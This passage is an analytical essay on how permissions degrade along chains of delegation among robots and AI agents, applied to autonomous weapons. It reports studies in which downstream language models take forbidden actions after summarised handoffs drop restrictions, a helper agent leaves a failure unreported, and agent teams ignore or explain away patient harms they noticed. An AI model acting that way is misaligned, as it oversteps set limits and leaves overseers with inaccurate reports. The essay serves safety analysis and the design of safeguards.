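1. A person's permission covers certain actions, places and times, and depends on conditions that the person had in mind.
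2. Each robot that passes on a task interprets the permission, and the next robot may interpret it differently. Circumstances also change in the meantime.
3. Robots further along the chain have no access to the conversation or preferences behind the permission.
4. Several interpretations can each be reasonable and still add up to something the person never intended to allow.
5. Robots act on the physical world, and many of their actions are irreversible.
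6. Therefore, robots should track what happens to a permission along the chain, and ask the person again when the risk becomes too high.

In one of Haklidir's examples, a resident tells a robot to "keep the house tidy". The robot assigns the kitchen to a second robot, which has a third throw away expired items. Most people would not think that tidying included throwing away their property.

Haklidir proposes a score for deciding when to ask again. With the weights from the paper's hospital example, it is

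Γ = 0.4 · I + 0.2 · t + 0.2 · D + 0.2 · A

Here I is how irreversible the action is, t is the time since the person gave permission, D is the number of delegations and A is how ambiguous the permission is. Each is on a scale from 0 to 1, with t measured against a maximum of eight hours and D against a maximum of five delegations. A robot giving a patient oral medicine, three hours and three delegations after the patient agreed to "daily care", scores 0.495. This exceeds the threshold of 0.45, so the robot has to ask. Moving a pillow scores 0.215, which is below the threshold.

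A missile strike is completely irreversible. Two hours and three delegations after a fairly clear order (A = 0.1), it would score 0.59. But an equally lethal strike straight after a perfectly clear order, with one delegation, would score only 0.44, low enough to go ahead. Haklidir avoids this result by requiring fresh permission for every irreversible action, whatever its score. For weapons, that rule decides nearly every case. Haklidir presents the weights as illustrations that would need calibrating in each field.

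The comparison with weapons has a more serious limit, because the person who permits a strike may not be the person at risk. A patient's consent protects the patient, and a robot that asks again is asking the person it might harm. In the strike, the permission that can degrade is the commander's order. The commander may be in no danger, and the people at the harbour never consented to anything. If the commander gave the order without enough care for them, passing it on unchanged would not help them.

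### An order that loses its limits in a summary

Suppose the commander orders attacks on radars near the harbour, but only after the intelligence cell has confirmed which ones are military. A program shortens the order to "Attack harbour radars; confirmation pending." The summary still mentions the confirmation, but the next program could treat that as background information rather than a reason to wait.

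Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested this kind of loss with language models doing office tasks, such as sharing a document that lacks security approval. In each trial, a reviewer correctly recognised that something was missing and that the action had to wait. The researchers varied how the handoff conveyed this to another model, which then chose an action without seeing the full policy. They ran 1,296 trials with six model configurations.

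When the handoff passed on the restriction unchanged, the last model never took the forbidden action. Summarising through several steps weakened or removed the restriction in 97.2 per cent of handoffs, and the last model took the forbidden action in 31.9 per cent of trials. Handoffs that left the missing approval for someone to resolve later weakened the restriction less often (76.7 per cent) but led to the forbidden action more often (60.8 per cent of trials).

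The damage was easy to repair. The researchers took 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, and restored four pieces of information: that the action must stop, what has to happen first, who can resolve it and what to do meanwhile. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2 per cent to zero. In a related test, restoring only the stop label prevented them all, while restoring only the missing condition left the rate at 73.4 per cent. The commander's order should therefore begin with "Do not attack near the harbour" and then name the intelligence cell, the confirmation it must give and the radars to attack in the meantime.

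The experiment is good evidence that the wording of a handoff can change what the next agent does, because the underlying permissions stayed the same. The percentages do not estimate how often real systems would fail, since the researchers designed the handoffs to put pressure on the restriction and told the last model not to treat a mere caveat as a reason to stop.

It supports Haklidir's premises about interpretation and lost context. It gives less support to counting delegations, because software can copy a fixed restriction through ten links unchanged, and a careless summary can ruin it at the first link. Changed circumstances are a separate problem, because even a perfectly preserved order is out of date if the enemy moves a radar onto a hospital roof at 04:30.

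A coordinator can also add false information. In Stojanovska and colleagues' study, one coordinator told its helper to find the release year of the film *The Calamity Club*, which is a book. When questions concerned facts too recent for the models to know, a single agent with web search answered 75 per cent correctly, while agents that had to delegate answered 66 per cent correctly. On older facts, both scored 77 per cent. The study used models from 2025, so current ones may do better. In the strike, a program would have made the equivalent error if it had described the harbour's transmitter as "the military radar", because it would then have made the decision that the pilot expected the aircraft to make.

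Reports from the helper back to the coordinator matter too. One helper failed to open a web page and did not mention it, so its coordinator kept sending requests that ran into the same problem. *RobotUse* (2026) describes a better arrangement for robots, in which each handoff includes the sub-goal and its constraints. The agent doing the work reports back when it finishes, or when the sub-goal or constraints need rethinking.

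### Why agents in teams check less

A team can ignore a limit that all its members know about. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams running on the same model. In the main task, the agents wrote software to decide which of 100 hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They could not meet both, because treating the 27 patients needed for the first goal and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

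Each team had a manager and eight programmers. The manager divided the work into eight parts, and the programmers had no direct contact with one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the teams' software caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than software written by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

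Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, and therefore less likely to notice that it was missing patients. When they did notice, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. Across all five models, the share of cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents' software than for teams' software. The difference fell to 4 points after allowing for whether any agent had tested the software, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

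That calculation does not prove these behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed them rather than assigning them. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to the outcome of each run, although it had to support every label with a quotation.

Adding a group chat, having agents review each other's work and telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap. Naming one programmer safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software, raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points. Adding a written safety specification from the manager brought the total increase to 32 points.

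Results were weaker on the second task, in which the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task but the smallest on this one, at 3 points, so a good result on one task is poor evidence about the next. Naming a safety lead alone improved safety by only 1.5 points on average, while the lead and the specification together recovered about two thirds of the gap. Diffusion of responsibility also explained much less of the difference on this task. In a third set of tasks, where agents wrote consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead brought teams running on Opus 4.1 above the level of a single agent.

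### From hospital software to weapons

These experiments show what can go wrong in a weapon's software, but not how often it would. The coordinating program may not be a language model, and the aircraft have only minutes to test anything. Srinivasan and colleagues also studied only Claude models. The conflict between goals is realistic, however, because a commander may want every radar destroyed and no civilians harmed, and may not be able to have both.

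Conventional software can have the same gap, though not because it avoids responsibility. One module checks the fuel, another checks the boundary and a third checks that the signal comes from a radar. Each may work perfectly while nothing checks whether the whole strike still makes sense. Engineers can look for this gap without an experiment by asking which part of the system would stop an attack that had passed every module's check.

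Copying the safety lead directly into a weapon would be risky. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that it is often sensible for an agent to stay within its assigned task, since exceeding it can also cause harm. In a weapon, the lead should be able to stop any strike but not start or redirect one. It should also run on different software from the aircraft, or it may make the same mistakes and so approve them. Because a program cannot be held accountable for a death, a person must still be responsible for the lead's decisions.

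### Limiting the chain

An obvious safeguard is to cap the number of times a task can be delegated. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for controlling what AI agents can access, supports delegation up to a fixed depth. The idea dates back to at least 1999, when Ellison, Frantz and colleagues described, in *SPKI Certificate Theory*, digital certificates that grant permissions as well as identify people. According to the RFC Editor, which publishes internet standards, they considered a numerical limit on delegation but chose a simple yes or no on whether a permission could be passed on.

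A cap on handovers helps because a commander can investigate three links but probably not thirty. But it treats every link alike. The coastal strike has three handovers (commander to pilot, pilot to program, and program to aircraft), so a cap of two would rule it out even if the program were its most reliable part. Developers could also get around the cap by combining two programs into one product. A cap is probably most useful as a backstop against chains that nobody planned.

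Another option is to stop machines from passing on the authority to use lethal force. Haklidir's framework has a similar default: a robot may not delegate a permission unless the person has said it can. In the strike, the pilot would sign a firing grant for each of the four aircraft before launch, and the program could choose only among those four. A faulty program could then never arm a fifth aircraft or one from another squadron. Signing the grants takes the pilot little time. But the program would still influence who dies, because sending an aircraft to the harbour largely determines what it will find there. To prevent that, the pilot would have to assign each aircraft its own sector, but then the program could no longer send a replacement when one failed.

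A third option is to require a person's approval at set points. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes "liability firebreaks", where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and get new authority from a person. A coordinating program has nothing to lose and cannot be liable, so in a weapons system it would have to stop and ask. People start to approve frequent requests without reading them, so the paper suggests interrupting them only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. This would work for the strike if the aircraft could recognise an uncertain case, but Danks doubts that such systems are good at noticing when their context has changed.

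### When nobody can answer

The military objection to these limits is that they take time and depend on communications. If an enemy crew switches on its radar for 60 seconds and approval takes 90, the radar will be off before the aircraft can fire. The enemy could also stop an aircraft that must ask before firing just by jamming its radio. Nichols wants agents that keep working when they are cut off, and those agents could not wait for an answer either.

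This is a strong objection to requiring approval during an attack. It is much weaker against a cap or ban on delegating lethal authority, because an aircraft's weapon controller can check signed grants without a radio link. People can also give some approvals before launch. The order could allow an aircraft that loses contact to attack radars on the headland until its grant expires, but forbid it to attack anything near the harbour.

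Under that rule, the enemy could protect its radars by placing them beside the harbour and jamming the aircraft, which would endanger the crews who flew in afterwards. A commander might decide that this risk justifies letting the aircraft attack there without approval. But the decision should depend on evidence of how well the aircraft distinguishes military radars from civilian ones in harbours. Jamming prevents the aircraft from requesting approval, but it provides no evidence that the aircraft can tell them apart.

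Withdrawing permission is harder still. If the commander learns at 04:30 that a radar on the headland now stands on a hospital roof, nobody can recall a jammed aircraft whose permission runs until 04:50. For those 20 minutes, the hospital's safety depends on what the aircraft can recognise for itself. A ten-minute permission would cut that period to ten minutes or less, but give the aircraft less time to find any radar.
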